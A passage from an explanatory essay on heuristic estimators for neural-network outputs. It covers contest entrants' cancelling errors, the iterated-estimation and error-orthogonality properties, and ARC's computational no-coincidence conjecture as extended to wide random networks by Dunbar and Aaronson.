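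Fitting makes it more likely that errors cancel, because it favors whatever lowers the final error. Pepper trained a correction to the estimator's pairwise averages, which made the final means more accurate but the pairwise averages themselves less accurate. Inserting the true pairwise averages into the trained version then raised the error from $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, because the correction had learned to compensate for other faults. jamesrahenry counts three independent reports of such cancellation among the contest's entrants.

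A small final error is weak evidence that an estimator has the correlations right, especially if someone fitted its constants to that error. Wu and colleagues' published algorithm has no fitted constants, so its errors are easier to interpret, but errors from different layers could still partly cancel.

The 26-fold and 31-fold reductions in error show how much the answer depends on accurate means and covariances. They don't measure how much a better covariance formula would help, because inserting true values at every layer also removes all error carried over from earlier layers, whatever its cause, and no real estimator can do that.

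The entrants' results also conflict. When Pepper supplied the true third and fourth cumulants of individual neurons and left the covariances to the estimator, the error fell about 500-fold. trim_qewas seems to have made the same substitution, but accuracy improved by only 2 percent. The fitted constants in trim_qewas's estimator may already have compensated for the missing cumulants, but neither write-up shows whether they did. Contest reports like these also deserve some caution, since by trim_qewas's own count, 51 of the project's 396 recorded findings refute one of its earlier results.

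### What a good estimator's errors should look like

Even a perfect reasoner's estimate can get worse after a valid argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives the example of a sum $A+B+C$, where each term is $+1$ or $-1$ and nothing else is known. The best estimate is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ moves it to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$ and the error has grown from 1 to 2. The proof makes the error larger in this one case out of four and smaller in the other three, so a single error, or a single change in error, is a poor test of an estimator.

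*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a better one, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The notation $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ means the estimate of a quantity $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78.

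Before seeing the first proof, the estimator knows that its next estimate will lie between 85.5 and 94.5, depending on the digit. Its best guess for that next estimate should be the average, 90, which is its present estimate. If it expected to move up, it should have moved already. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation:

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \quad\text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

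A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates carry no information about the error either:

$$\mathbb{G}\Big(\big(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1)\,\Big|\,\Pi_2\Big) = 0 \quad\text{whenever } \Pi_1, \Pi_2 \subseteq \Pi.$$

An estimator can miss a correlation and still give the best estimate possible from the quantities it has computed. In the example of the three signs, suppose $Z$ is equally likely to be $XY$ or $-XY$, and the estimator hasn't computed the third cumulant. That cumulant is either 1 or $-1$, so the probability of three plus signs is either 1/4 or 0. The estimate of 1/8 is wrong by 1/8 in both cases, but nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low without computing the cumulant.

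If an error is predictable, the estimator could have removed it. In the contest, covariance propagation's estimates at 32 layers are too high by a nearly constant factor, so larger estimates have larger errors, and multiplying by pscamillo's 0.992 helps. jamesrahenry reports that another entrant later arrived at 0.9928 independently. After the multiplication, the estimates no longer predict their errors in this way. But the fitted factor explains none of the correlations that cause the bias, so removing a predictable error is not enough to show that we understand its cause.

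The test can also expose faults that don't show up in the final error. trim_qewas trained a model to predict the estimator's errors in the neurons' standard deviations. On networks the model had not seen, it explained 84 percent of the variation in those errors. Yet the best fraction of the predicted errors to subtract was zero, presumably because other errors had come to balance them.

### Doubts about whether such an estimator exists

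The two properties are hard to use in a search for an estimator. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator could cheat to satisfy iterated estimation, by recognizing its own code inside the expression and returning the required answer. The properties also don't constrain the estimator on simple inputs, since every equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that anyone can check from outside. Pick a distribution of problems $Y$ and a quantity $X$ that is easy to compute for each. An estimator $f$ is "$X$-accurate" if

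$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0,$$

which holds exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ to the estimate can't reduce the mean squared error. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$ with $c_1$ and $c_2$ independent standard Gaussians. The estimator $3c_2$ is right on average and its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. But they are correlated with $c_1$, and adding $2c_1$ removes them completely.

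This version ran into trouble in both of the cases they studied:

- **Products of correlated Gaussians.** They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator of the expected product is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any form is practical. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions.
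- **The permanent of a matrix**, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Regression on three simple predictors gives an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural estimator avoids this and isn't accurate.

They conclude that the outside version is unlikely to succeed, and leave open whether any formal version captures the intuition.

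The 2022 paper listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Some are simple, such as giving the right value for a constant, adding up correctly, and ignoring repeated or irrelevant arguments. The estimator should also respect proofs and presume independence by default. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six. The paper's own cumulant method often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

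Selective arguments can also bias an estimate, even when every argument is valid. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 50 of them $+1$ and 50 of them $-1$. Someone who supplies proofs only for the positive terms moves the estimate from 0, which is correct, to 50. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* accepts that a person who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. This matters for safety because an estimate of a network's risk would be only as trustworthy as the process that chose what to explain.

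### Must a large coincidence have an explanation?

The hope behind this research is that every sufficiently large error has a reason that someone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated the idea for mathematics in 2023, as the principle that outrageous coincidences don't happen without a reason. ARC turned it into a precise claim, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes the conjecture and extends it to neural networks.

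ARC's version concerns random reversible circuits, which turn strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit is unusual if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. The expected number of such outputs is 1,024. If the outputs behave independently, the chance of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

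The presumption of independence would therefore be enormously wrong about a circuit with no hits. The conjecture is that there is a fast program for checking a proposed explanation of a circuit. The program must accept at least one explanation for every unusual circuit, but none for 99 percent of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may accept explanations for up to 1 percent of circuits, which is vastly more than the number of unusual ones.

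Dunbar and Aaronson wanted the same test for neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Here the weights are random and the inputs are fixed, whereas propagation estimates averages over random inputs with the weights fixed. They show that wide, deep random networks have this near-independence exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian input is zero. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU doesn't, because its average is 0.399, but subtracting 0.399 from its output makes it meet them.

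The covariance series explains why. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the weights so that each output keeps the same variance from layer to layer. They then follow the correlation $\rho$ between a network's values on two inputs. For the shifted ReLU, the next layer's correlation is

$$\frac{1}{0.341}\left(\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \cdots\right) \approx 0.73\,\rho + 0.23\,\rho^2 + \cdots$$

A small correlation shrinks by about 27 percent at each layer, so after 20 layers it is about 500 times smaller. An ordinary ReLU adds a constant term of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, so even two uncorrelated inputs become correlated, and their correlation approaches 1 as depth increases. The proof relies on an expansion that ignores the smallest effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth.

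For these networks, the proposed coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they would take its truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable networks could be common, and we should expect to find inscrutable parts inside real AI models.

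Even a proof of the conjecture would leave much of ARC's plan open. It would show that explanations exist and that a program can check them, but not that anyone can find them. The conjecture is also about random networks, whereas ARC is worried about trained ones. And it covers only coincidences that are far too improbable to be luck. An error of half a percent in a network's average output, like that of trim_qewas's estimator, could be the combined effect of millions of small correlations with no common reason, and the conjecture doesn't imply that such an error has a short explanation.
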